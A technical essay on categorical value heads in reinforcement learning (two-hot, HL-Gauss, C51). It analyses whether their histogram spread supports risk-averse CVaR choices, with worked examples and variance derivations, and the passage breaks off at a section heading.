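# Categorical value estimates as a source of uncertainty for cautious agents

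## Histograms of value and what a cautious agent needs from them

A categorical value estimate is a prediction of future reward in the form of a histogram. A neural network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of possible reward totals, and the probability-weighted average of those totals serves as the single-number estimate. The format is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions to take from rewards and penalties. It has spread since 2017, mostly because large networks train better with it, and by 2026 it appears in game-playing programs, robots and the training of language models.

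An agent that must avoid bad outcomes needs to measure how badly things could go and how little it knows. A histogram of value has a width and a lower tail as well as an average, so it may provide both measures without extra work. Whether it does depends on why the histogram is wide, which can have several quite different causes.

### Return, value and the categorical head

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return from time $t$ is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

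$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). If the environment or the policy involves chance, the return is random, since the same action in the same state can end well one time and badly the next. The value of a state is the expected return from it, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, and the value of an action in a state is the expected return after taking it there.

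Many algorithms train a value network on a bootstrapped target instead of waiting until the episode ends and using the actual return. The target adds one observed reward to the network's own discounted estimate at the next state, giving $r + \gamma V(s')$. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the estimate at the next state is 10. The target is then 10, and if the current estimate is 8, training raises it, perhaps to 8.2. Because the target is partly an estimate, an error in one state's value spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

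A categorical value head changes the last layer of this network. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, define it as follows. The designer fixes $m$ evenly spaced values $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the bins. The network outputs one raw score $l_i$ per bin, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}, \qquad V = \sum_i p_i z_i.$$

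Training compares the network's histogram with a target histogram using cross-entropy, a loss that grows when the network gives little probability to bins where the target has a lot. In C51, the 2017 algorithm with 51 bins, the target represents the whole distribution of returns. HL-Gauss and two-hot targets each represent a single number, HL-Gauss as a bump and two-hot as a split between two neighbouring bins.

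Distributional reinforcement learning and HL-Gauss are easy to confuse because both output a histogram. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, treat the total reward as a probability distribution and build a theory of learning on that. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, state that HL-Gauss does not model the random return. In a footnote, Murphy makes the same point about all training on single-number targets. A histogram output is therefore no evidence that the network was trained to predict the spread of returns.

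### Mean, variance and the worst tenth

Take a head with five bins, and suppose it outputs these probabilities for some action:

| Return | Probability | Probability × return | Probability × return² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.04 | −0.4 | 4.0 |
| −5 | 0.10 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 28.0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 4.0 | 45.0 |

The value estimate is 4.0. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, 45 − 16 = 29, so the standard deviation is about 5.4. Variance is an awkward measure for a cautious agent, though, because unexpectedly good results raise it just as bad ones do.

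Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad side. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and it comes from finance, where the outcomes are gains and losses on a portfolio. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, writes it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \le F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)\right],$$

where $Z$ is the random return and $F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)$ is its $\alpha$-quantile, the level below which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes lies. For a smooth distribution that is the whole story. With a histogram, a bin can straddle the cut. In the table the 10% quantile is −5, but the outcomes at or below −5 make up 14% of the total, so the formula as it stands averages over too much. The exact version averages the quantiles themselves:

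$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

In practice this means counting all of the −10 bin and only 0.06 of the −5 bin:

$$\frac{0.04 \times (-10) + 0.06 \times (-5)}{0.10} = -7.$$

An action with a value of 4 can have a 10% CVaR of −7. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks, it moves toward the worst outcome.

No set of probabilities on these five bins can give a CVaR below −10, even if the real disaster would mean a loss of 50. Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the range. A narrow one cuts off extreme returns, while a wide one with the same number of bins makes every bin coarse. They focus on the damage to the mean, but for an agent that acts on the lower tail, the returns that are cut off may matter most.

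An action's value averages over all its outcomes, so it can hide a bad tail. Prasad built a small test environment, RiskyGrid, that isolates this problem. At each step of a corridor, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus $g$ with equal probability. At the largest setting, $g = 2$, the gamble pays 2.5 or −1.5. Both actions have the same mean, so an agent that maximises value has no reason to prefer either, but the 10% CVaR is 0.5 for the safe action and −1.5 for the gamble. An agent that will play thousands of rounds and can absorb the losses may reasonably ignore this difference. If a single −1.5 represents a broken robot or an injured person, the safe action is better.

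Prasad points out that CVaR and the mean can rank actions differently only when the actions' return distributions differ in shape. If one action's returns are the other's plus a constant, both measures rank the two actions in the same order. A cautious agent therefore depends less on the width of any one histogram than on how the histograms of its available actions differ.

### Where the width comes from

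Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails. After a million plays the agent knows the odds almost exactly, but a correct histogram still has two equal spikes, at 0 and 10. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in outcomes that remains however much data the agent has. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) connects the term with the statistical scatter from repeating the same experiment many times. In reinforcement learning, the policy also contributes to the scatter. A robot that makes occasional random moves beside a staircase has a more variable return than one that walks straight beside it, and a different policy would reduce that variation even though more data would not.

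A lever that the agent has never pulled may give a reward of exactly 5 every time, with no chance involved. The agent's uncertainty about the lever is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data, and a few pulls would remove it. According to *Machine Learning*, the term usually refers in that field to uncertainty about the trained model's parameters.

The network will still output a histogram for the lever, because a softmax always produces probabilities that add up to one. For an unfamiliar action, those probabilities depend on what the weights learned from similar inputs. The histogram may be wide, or it may have a narrow peak in the wrong place. Nothing in the head's design makes it widen where data are missing, so researchers often train an ensemble of separately initialised networks and use their disagreement as the measure of ignorance.

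The last example is a button that always pays 5. The agent has pressed it a thousand times, so the payoff is neither random nor unknown to the agent. Yet the head outputs a probability of 0.25 on 0, 0.50 on 5 and 0.25 on 10. All of that width comes from the training method. HL-Gauss produces it deliberately, spreading one exact target number over about six bins at the setting that Farebrother and colleagues use by default. Width can also arise by accident, and Prasad lists approximation error, bootstrapping, artifacts of the representation and optimisation noise as possible causes.

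The button's histogram would be correct for a bet on two fair coins that pays 5 for each head, which returns 0, 5 or 10 with exactly those probabilities. The network could also output the same histogram for the untouched lever. A cautious agent should respond differently in each case. It should avoid the bet if a return of zero would be unacceptable, leave the lever alone until it can try it safely, and press the button without hesitation. Because the three histograms are identical, the agent needs another source of information to tell the cases apart.

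The usual terms, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", do not help much here because there are three situations to distinguish. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that machine learning researchers have given the two terms too many meanings, and in particular that they repeatedly blur the distinction between a model's predictions and the process that generates the data. Width from the training method appears in the predictions but not in that process, and more data will not remove it as long as the method keeps adding it. Calling this width aleatoric because it is irreducible would be a mistake, and a harmful one if it leads an agent to avoid the button.

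Their alternative starts with the decision the agent has to make and the loss from each possible mistake. Uncertainty is then the loss the agent should expect even when it chooses as well as its beliefs allow. This is the variance if the task is to guess a number under squared error, and the entropy if the task is to state probabilities under a logarithmic penalty. Two people with different decisions to make can therefore have good reason to measure the uncertainty of the same prediction differently. A cautious agent's decision is a choice between actions, so the quality of its uncertainty estimates should show in those choices.

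### Three tests of a usable spread

The weakest requirement is mean calibration, which means that predicted values match average outcomes. For example, one collects the states where the value estimate is about 5 and checks that the returns that followed average about 5. This check uses only the histogram's mean, so a spike and a broad hump with the same mean get the same score. *Start Classifying* (2026), which trains language models with a categorical head, reports better calibration of this kind, measured on the single number decoded from the histogram.

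Distribution calibration is stricter and requires predicted intervals to contain outcomes as often as their stated probability. If the head puts the 10% quantile at −5 in one state and at 2 in another, over many such states about one return in ten should fall below the quantile predicted for its state.

The most demanding requirement, which can be called the safer-action test, is that the head's histograms correctly identify the safer of two actions available in a state. The tester computes each action's CVaR from the histograms and checks whether the action that looks safer actually is. The direct way to check is to play both actions many times from the same starting point. A simulator makes this possible because it can restart from a saved snapshot, and Prasad relies on this to compare learned distributions with real ones.

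A head can do perfectly on mean calibration and still fail here. Give the agent a choice between the button, which always pays 5, and the single-coin bet, which pays 0 or 10. Suppose the head's outputs are these:

| | True returns | Head's probabilities for 0, 5, 10 | True mean | Estimated mean | True 10% CVaR | Estimated 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | always 5 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
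| Coin bet | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Both value estimates are exactly right. An agent that maximises the estimated CVaR chooses the coin bet and gets nothing half the time. Ignoring the histograms and picking at random would have been better, because the agent would then have chosen the button half the time.

Checking distribution calibration would have caught this problem, since the coin bet returns 0 far more often than 5% of the time. But calibration is usually averaged over many situations, which can hide errors. Suppose the head outputs 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 for both the button and the coin bet, and the agent meets the two equally often. Across all plays, 0 comes up a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 10 a quarter of the time, so the pooled calibration is perfect. Yet the head gives both actions a CVaR of 0, which doesn't help the agent choose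 between them. Prasad similarly objects that an aggregate score cannot distinguish errors that affect nobody's decision from errors exactly where a cautious user acts on the distribution.

If the histograms were calibrated for each state and action separately, so that each one matched the true distribution of returns, the CVaRs would be correct and so would the agent's choice. Checking this requires repeating every action many times in every state, which takes a lot of computation in a simulator and is usually impossible outside one.

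The safer-action test is not always harder to pass than distribution calibration, either. A head that made every histogram twice as wide as it should be would fail distribution calibration but still rank the button above the coin bet, because the button's true width is zero and stays zero when doubled. Relative widths are enough when the means are equal, but when the means differ, the agent has to weigh a gain in value against a worse tail, so it also needs to know the size of the spread.

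### What present systems do with the histogram

Categorical heads are popular for reasons that have little to do with caution. Farebrother and colleagues replaced the usual squared-error loss with HL-Gauss and improved performance on Atari games, chess, Wordle and robotic manipulation, including a 67% gain on a large-scale manipulation task. They attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. A head can provide that benefit even if the width of its histogram is meaningless. Murphy writes that even methods that do learn the distribution of returns usually train the critic (the network that estimates value) on the distribution, then use the distribution's expected value to train the actor (the network that chooses actions).

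The robot model π∗0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a prominent recent example. It controls robot arms that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, train it with the help of a separate value network that outputs a histogram with 201 bins. The return reflects the number of steps left until success, and the value network learns from the returns that actually followed each moment in the recordings, without bootstrapping. The method reduces each histogram to its mean and uses the means at two moments to compute an advantage, which measures how much better or worse things went than the value network had predicted. It then compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and passes the one-bit result to the robot's policy as a short text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The conference version by Amin and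 colleagues (2026) keeps this design. Neither version's training method uses the variance or the lower tail of the histogram.

This is slightly unfortunate, because the histogram is trained on observed returns and so has a fair chance of reflecting real variation. If a robot usually folds a shirt quickly but occasionally fails completely, the training data should include both outcomes, and the network could learn a histogram with two peaks. But the recordings mix human demonstrations, expert corrections and attempts by several generations of the robot's policy. Part of any spread in the histogram would come from that mixture, so the spread would overstate how much a single policy's returns vary.

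The other main example comes from language models. In *Start Classifying*, a critic with 101 bins estimates from each partial answer how likely the finished answer is to be correct, and the training algorithm, PPO, uses those estimates to determine which parts of the answer to reinforce. PPO receives only the decoded mean: "no higher-order distributional statistic is passed to the actor". The paper contrasts its approach with DisPPO, another 2026 method for language models, which learns the full distribution of returns through its quantiles.

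A smaller body of work uses the spread itself. Prasad points to agents that choose actions by CVaR, automated-driving research that monitors the learned distribution as a safety signal, and studies that plot it to explain an agent's behavior. All of these assume the spread is accurate, so a value head with good means but a meaningless tail, which is harmless in π∗0.6, could steer them toward the more dangerous action.

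## Theory: what each training target puts into the spread

A value head learns to reproduce its target histograms, so the width of its output depends first of all on how wide those targets are. Two-hot, HL-Gauss and C51 each turn the same experience into a different histogram. For all three, one can derive how wide the head's histogram would be after perfect training, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit every state exactly. Real training adds errors, but reducing them will not help if the width has the wrong meaning even under perfect training.

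### Building the targets

Let the bins sit at $z_1, \dots, z_m$ with a distance $\Delta$ between neighbours, and let $y$ be the number that the head should predict, for instance the bootstrapped target $r + \gamma V(s')$. A two-hot target divides all the probability between the two bins on either side of $y$. If $y$ lies between $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$, the target probabilities are

$$q_i = \frac{z_{i+1} - y}{\Delta}, \qquad q_{i+1} = \frac{y - z_i}{\Delta}.$$

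The nearer bin gets the larger share, and the mean comes out at exactly $y$. With bins 0.5 apart, a target of 1.4 puts 0.2 on the bin at 1.0 and 0.8 on the bin at 1.5. (The formula that Farebrother and colleagues print has the two weights the wrong way round, which would give a mean of 1.1. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, have them right, under the name HL-Projected.)

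The variance of a two-hot target is $(y - z_i)(z_{i+1} - y)$. It is zero when $y$ falls exactly on a bin and reaches its maximum, $\Delta^2/4$, when $y$ falls halfway between two. This variance depends only on where $y$ lies on the grid, but it can still affect a cautious agent. On the same grid, a sure payoff of 1.0 and a sure payoff of 1.4 both have a 10% CVaR of 1.0, so the agent would value them equally.

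HL-Gauss centres a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ on $y$ and gives each bin the area that lies over it:

$$q_i = \Phi\left(\frac{z_i + \Delta/2 - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{z_i - \Delta/2 - y}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If some of the bell curve sticks out beyond the last bin, the method rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to one. The designer chooses $\sigma$, and Farebrother and colleagues use $\sigma = 0.75\Delta$ unless they state otherwise.

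Both of these methods start from a single number. C51 starts from the whole histogram that the network outputs at the next state. It takes each bin $z_j$ of that histogram, moves it to $r + \gamma z_j$, and so gets a shifted and slightly shrunken copy of the next state's distribution. The moved points rarely land exactly on bins. C51 therefore divides the probability of each one between its two neighbours by the two-hot rule, a step called projection, and adds up what every bin receives:

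$$q_i = \sum_j p_j(s')\, h_i(r + \gamma z_j), \qquad h_i(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|x - z_i|}{\Delta}\right).$$

Suppose the next state's histogram has probability 0.5 on −5 and 0.5 on 5, the reward is 0.2, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bins are again 0.5 apart. The two spikes move to −4.8 and 5.2. After projection, the target has 0.3 on −5, 0.2 on −4.5, 0.3 on 5 and 0.2 on 5.5, so it still shows both possible outcomes, slightly blurred. A two-hot or HL-Gauss target for the same transition would be a narrow bump near 0.2, because the mean of the next state's histogram is zero.

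### The variance after perfect training

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy and visits a state many times. The target changes from visit to visit because the reward and the next state do. Averaged over the visits, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_i \mathbb{E}[q_i]\,\log p_i,$$

and the probabilities that make it smallest are $p_i = \mathbb{E}[q_i]$. In other words, the perfectly fitted head outputs the average of all its target histograms. Imani and colleagues prove a version of this for the histogram loss, the family of losses to which HL-Gauss belongs. If the support has no ends, the best possible histogram is the distribution of the target numbers, smoothed by the Gaussian and then cut into bins. They use the result to study errors in the mean, but the variance follows from it too.

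An average of histograms is wide for two reasons. The individual histograms have some width, and their centres differ. The law of total variance says that the two contributions simply add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{head}) = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}[\text{variance of one target histogram}].$$

For HL-Gauss, the variance of one target histogram is very nearly $\sigma^2 + \Delta^2/12$. The small second term arises because binning moves all the probability in each bin to its centre. At the default setting, the variance is about $0.65\Delta^2$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 bins.

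What remains is $\mathrm{Var}(y)$, and this depends on which number the designer uses as the target. With one-step bootstrapped targets, the fitted head has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big) + \sigma^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

The return itself has a different variance. Writing $G'$ for the return from the next state on, the same law gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G' \mid s')\big].$$

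The first term comes from randomness in the next step, both in the reward and in how good the next state is. The second comes from all the randomness after that. One-step HL-Gauss keeps the first term but loses the second, because $V(s')$ is only the mean return from the next state, not the spread around it. In the head's spread, a constant chosen by the designer replaces the second term.

One-step HL-Gauss can miss most of the return's variance. In an environment where each step gives an independent random reward with variance 1 and nothing else is random, the return has a variance of $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 50 for $\gamma = 0.99$. One-step HL-Gauss gives 1 plus the variance added by smoothing. Longer bootstrapped targets, which sum several observed rewards before relying on the network's estimate, capture more of the variance, but the share grows slowly with the number of steps. A ten-step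 target would capture about 18% here.

If the target is the full observed return, with no bootstrapping, then $y = G$ and the head's variance is $\mathrm{Var}(G) + \sigma^2 + \Delta^2/12$. This is the true variance plus a known constant, which the user can subtract. The head also preserves the shape of the return distribution, apart from the blur. So HL-Gauss can produce a usable return distribution when trained on full returns, even though its designers did not intend it to model one. With one-step targets, subtracting the constant leaves only the variance from the next step's randomness.

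For C51, let $v(s)$ be the variance of the fitted histogram at state $s$. Each target is a shifted copy of the next state's histogram, so it carries that histogram's variance, shrunk by $\gamma^2$, and projection then adds a little more:

$$v(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] + \kappa(s), \qquad 0 \le \kappa(s) \le \frac{\Delta^2}{4}.$$

Apart from the projection term $\kappa$, this is the equation for the true variance. C51 passes later risk back from state to state, just as ordinary value learning passes back later reward.

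| Training target | Variance of the perfectly fitted head |
|---|---|
| Two-hot, one-step | $\mathrm{Var}(r + \gamma V(s'))$ + at most $\Delta^2/4$ |
| HL-Gauss, one-step | $\mathrm{Var}(r + \gamma V(s')) + \sigma^2 + \Delta^2/12$ |
| HL-Gauss, full observed returns | $\mathrm{Var}(G) + \sigma^2 + \Delta^2/12$ |
| C51 | $\mathrm{Var}(r + \gamma V(s')) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ + at most $\Delta^2/4$ |

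None of these formulas has a term for how much data the agent has. They describe the limit of unlimited data, where no ignorance remains to represent, but the same reasoning applies to a small sample. A head that fits its data perfectly outputs the average of the target histograms it has been trained on so far. After a single visit to a state, a head trained on observed returns has one bump at the return from that visit, and the bump's width comes only from the smoothing. If one visit in a hundred ends in disaster, there is a 60% chance that the first fifty visits include no disaster, and then the histogram has no lower tail. Scarce data tends to make these histograms too narrow, but an agent that uses width to measure its ignorance needs them to be wider when data is scarce.

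The formulas also assume that the policy and the value estimates are fixed. In ordinary training both keep changing, so the head averages over old and new targets, and the difference between them adds width that does not come from chance. If the network cannot tell two states apart, it outputs a mixture of their histograms, and the gap between their values also looks like risk.

### Spread that C51 creates from nothing

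C51 has the right equation for passing risk along, but its projection term also gets passed along, and it accumulates. The clearest case is an environment with no randomness, where the correct histogram is a single spike in every state. The equation for C51's variance then reduces to $v(s) = \gamma^2 v(s') + \kappa(s)$. Applying it again at the next state, and the one after that, gives

$$v(s) = \kappa(s) + \gamma^2 \kappa(s') + \gamma^4 \kappa(s'') + \dots \le \frac{\Delta^2}{4}\left(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots\right) = \frac{\Delta^2}{4(1-\gamma^2)}.$$

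The bound on the standard deviation is 1.15 bin spacings at $\gamma = 0.9$, about 3.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 11 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The argument also applies in stochastic environments, where the same quantity limits how far C51 can overstate the true variance, provided no probability reaches the ends of the support.

How close C51 comes to the bound depends on the rewards. A state that loops back to itself with a constant reward stays far below it, because its histogram never spreads beyond the two bins around the true value. Its standard deviation is therefore at most half a spacing. Two states that lead to each other can come much closer to the bound. In one example with the usual Atari settings (51 bins from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart), one state always gives a reward of 0.2 and the other −0.2. The true returns are about 0.1 and −0.1, with no uncertainty. But nearly every step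 moves the probability to a point about halfway between two bins, where projection adds the most variance. The fitted histogram is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1.4 and a 10% CVaR about 2.5 below the mean.

This could lead a cautious agent to choose the worse action. Suppose one action ends the episode immediately with a certain return of 1, while another leads through a long, equally certain sequence of small rewards to a return of 1.5. If those rewards don't line up with the grid, the longer plan may have an estimated CVaR of about −1, and the agent will reject it. One-step HL-Gauss avoids this problem because it passes only the mean from one state to the next, so the smoothing doesn't accumulate. The remedy for C51 is a finer grid. Using 201 bins over the same range divides the bound on the standard deviation by four, to about 0.35.

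### A coin flip one step away

A small example shows the difference between losing later risk and keeping it. An agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of −1, and a risky action, which gives no immediate reward but leads to a second state where the reward is +5 or −5 with equal probability. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The bins are 0.5 apart, with one at zero, and $\sigma$ is 0.375, which is the default 0.75 times the bin width.

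With one-step HL-Gauss, the second state's head learns from targets of +5 and −5 and outputs two bumps. Their mean is 0. The target for the risky action is then $0 + 0 = 0$ on every single visit, so its histogram is one bump around zero:

| Bin | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0004 | 0.022 | 0.230 | 0.495 | 0.230 | 0.022 | 0.0004 |

The worst tenth of this histogram consists of everything at −1 and below, plus about 0.077 of probability from the bin at −0.5. Its average, the gamble's CVaR, is −0.62. The safe action has the same bump centred on −1, so its CVaR is −1.62, and the agent takes the gamble.

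| | 10% CVaR, risky action | 10% CVaR, safe action | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True returns | −5 | −1 | safe |
| Two-hot, one-step | 0 | −1 | risky |
| HL-Gauss, one-step | −0.62 | −1.62 | risky |
| HL-Gauss, full observed returns | −5.56 | −1.62 | safe |
| C51 | −5 | −1 | safe |

C51 gets the exact answer here because every return falls on a bin, so projection does not blur the distribution. HL-Gauss on full returns makes both actions look about 0.6 worse than they are, but it ranks them correctly.

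An agent that cares only about the mean should take the gamble, since 0 is better than −1. The one-step HL-Gauss agent does the same. When an action's immediate outcome is certain, its estimated CVaR is its value minus a nearly constant amount, which varies only slightly with the value's position on the grid. Subtracting the same amount from every action changes no decision, so the agent behaves as if it were risk-neutral even though it applies a risk-averse rule to its histograms. The head's histogram does show the risk in the second state, where it has two clear peaks, but by then the agent has already taken the gamble and has no choice left to make.

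The example is designed to separate the methods. If the coin flip happened immediately after the risky action, one-step HL-Gauss would have targets of +5 and −5 for that action and would rank the two actions correctly. The method fails to the extent that risk lies beyond the next step, and in most tasks of any length, most of the risk does.

### Why HL-Gauss spread anyway

Imani and White (2018) introduced the histogram loss in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* to improve point predictions in regression, the task of predicting a number from some inputs. They wanted the benefit of training on a distribution "even if that distribution will subsequently not be used" except to compute its mean. On three data sets (the position of a CT scan slice in the body, the release year of songs and hourly bike rentals), the Gaussian version predicted at least as well as squared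 error, and it roughly halved the average error on the CT data.

Imani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the benefit of HL-Gauss comes from easier optimisation, with steadier gradients, and not from the extra information in a distribution. They used four data sets to test whether learning a distribution makes a network represent the data better, a more thorough test than the earlier one by Imani and White. A network trained to output a mixture of bell curves, which also models the full distribution, had an average error of 0.153 on the CT data, against 0.098 for HL-Gauss and 0.176 for squared error. When they gave a squared-error network the internal features that an HL-Gauss network had learned and retrained only its last layer, the error rose to 2.5. Adding the histogram as a side task for a squared-error network did not help either.

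They found that accuracy hardly changes for any $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 4 bin widths. Over that range, the standard deviation of a single target histogram grows about sevenfold. They recommend two bin widths, while Farebrother and colleagues use 0.75, so two networks that predict the same quantity equally well can differ by a factor of 2.5 in how uncertain they appear.

Farebrother and colleagues applied the loss to reinforcement learning in 2024. Their main experiment compared versions of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, with different losses and output layers. They tested each version on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game and 200 million frames per run. The other settings were nearly identical, but the histogram versions had a learning rate four times as high as the squared-error version. HL-Gauss scored highest, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. It beat squared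 error on about three quarters of the games, and on half of them by at least 10%.

They also trained agents on 17 games using a fixed dataset, a tenth of the recorded experience of earlier DQN agents. Agents trained with squared error got worse when training went on too long, while those trained with HL-Gauss and C51 stayed generally stable, and HL-Gauss again performed best. In a larger test, one network learned 40 games at once from recordings. Replacing C51 with HL-Gauss improved on the best earlier result by about 45%, although the cost of the experiment limited them to one run per configuration.

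HL-Gauss beat C51 in all of these comparisons without modelling the return distribution, and Farebrother and colleagues suggest that C51 may owe its success more to cross-entropy than to its model of the return. Consistent with this, a network with a softmax output, trained by squared error on the histogram's mean, did no better than an ordinary squared-error network, so the output format does not explain the gain. They also tried different amounts of smoothing ($\sigma$) on 13 games and judged each by the score. Choosing $\sigma$ this way is sensible for a game-playing agent, but it does not push $\sigma$ toward the actual variability of returns.

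Farebrother and colleagues' paper contradicts itself on how randomness affects the comparison between HL-Gauss and squared error. Atari games are deterministic, so researchers often add "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous action with probability 25% instead of taking the one the agent chose. According to the paper's text, HL-Gauss beats squared error with sticky actions and roughly ties with it without them, but the chart's caption has HL-Gauss ahead only without them. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because the main comparison on 60 games used sticky actions and HL-Gauss was clearly ahead there. The text is also consistent with another experiment, in which HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error when they added random noise to the rewards in a dataset.

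HL-Gauss is better at finding the mean despite noise, but with one-step targets its histogram does not reflect how much noise lies beyond the next step. Its robustness is therefore not a reason to trust the histogram in noisy environments. Most of its advantage also vanished when Farebrother and colleagues had it evaluate the fixed policy that generated a dataset, which is the case where the formulas above hold and the width has its clearest meaning.

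There is some evidence that the extra information in C51's targets helps. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of (Categorical) Distributional Loss*, trained modified versions of C51 on eight Atari games, removing progressively more of the information beyond the mean. Performance moved toward that of ordinary value learning. They argue that the distributional loss acts as a regulariser and, in agents with a separate policy network, encourages exploration of states whose return distribution the network has not yet matched. This is in slight tension with the claim that cross-entropy accounts for most of the benefit, but both could be true, since HL-Gauss may gain from its smoothing what C51 gains from the shape of its targets. The evidence consists of game scores, which are little help in deciding which histogram a cautious agent should trust.

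### What happens at the edges

All the variance formulas assume that the support, the range from the lowest bin to the highest, covers all the returns. C51 moves any return outside this range to the nearest end bin. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of losing 50 and otherwise returns 0, and the support runs from −10 to 10. The histogram then has 0.9 on 0 and 0.1 on −10, which gives the right probability for the loss but puts its size at 10 instead of 50.

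Clipping also raises the mean from −5 to −1. Any agent that goes by the mean will then prefer the gamble to a sure loss of 2, and bootstrapping carries the error back to every earlier state. C51's 10% CVaR would still favour the sure loss here, at −2 against −10 for the gamble. With one-step HL-Gauss, clipping the target distorts the mean in the same way, and one step earlier only the mean is left. Clipping at the top makes very good outcomes look less good, which matters much less to an agent trying to avoid disasters.

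HL-Gauss has an additional edge effect from its rescaling. Chang and colleagues write the resulting error in the mean as

$$(1 - Z)\,(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}),$$

where $Z$ is the share of the bell curve inside the support, and $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the averages of the parts inside and outside. If the target lies exactly on the lower end, half of the curve is outside, and rescaling the other half moves the mean up by $0.8\sigma$. The bump also loses its lower half, so the histogram has no tail below the predicted value at all. A target several $\sigma$ beyond the end leaves almost nothing to rescale, and an implementation has to clip it first. Imani and colleagues avoid most of this by adding empty bins worth $3\sigma$ at each end, but that requires knowing the range of the targets in advance. In reinforcement learning the range usually changes as the agent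 improves.

Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore let the network learn the two ends, $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$, during training. Their reason for keeping the support narrow comes from a bound on the squared error of the mean. The bound grows with the square of the larger end's distance from zero, so for the same mismatch between histograms, a support twice as wide allows four times the squared error. Their method, DySEL, minimises

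$$\alpha \max(|v_{\min}|, |v_{\max}|) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\big((1 - Z) - \epsilon\big).$$

The first term, the width penalty, pulls the ends of the support inward. The last, the leakage term, pushes them outward when more than a small share $\epsilon$ of the bell curve falls outside the support, and its weight $\lambda$ grows as long as this leakage continues. Without the width penalty, the support grew without limit, because cross-entropy is trivially low once all targets fall into a single bin. Removing the leakage term left the support too narrow on tasks where returns grow during training, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

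Chang and colleagues tested DySEL against HL-Gauss with a fixed support from −100 to 100, using 128 bins for both. On 11 simulated control tasks with ten runs each, DySEL did about as well on most and clearly better on some humanoid tasks. They think finer bins let the critic detect smaller differences in value. The learned ends of the support were nearly symmetric around zero, which they list as a limitation because returns seldom are.

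Learned supports help a cautious agent less than they seem to, because they cover the range of expected values, which can be much narrower than the range of returns. The leakage term measures how much of the Gaussian around a bootstrapped target falls outside the support. That target already averages over everything after the next step, so a rare return of −50 several steps ahead may never bring it near the edge. In that case, the leakage term does not widen the support to include −50.

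Learned supports also make the histogram's width harder to interpret. The number of bins is fixed and DySEL keeps $\sigma$ in a constant ratio to the bin width, so the bin width and $\sigma$ both grow in proportion to the support. If the support doubles during training, a state whose outcome was certain all along will end up with a histogram twice as wide. Anyone who compares widths between two points in training, or sets a fixed threshold for "too uncertain", would have to correct for this first.

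## Theory: from an accurate distribution to a cautious policy

Most of the theory about learned return distributions concerns C51 and its close relatives, because C51 carries risk from later states back to earlier ones and one-step HL-Gauss does not. Under idealised conditions, these methods learn distributions close to the true ones. A cautious agent must then estimate risk from the lower tails of those distributions and use the estimates to plan. Estimating risk from the tail can magnify a small error twentyfold, and a common planning method fails even when every distribution is exact.

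### Why the updates settle

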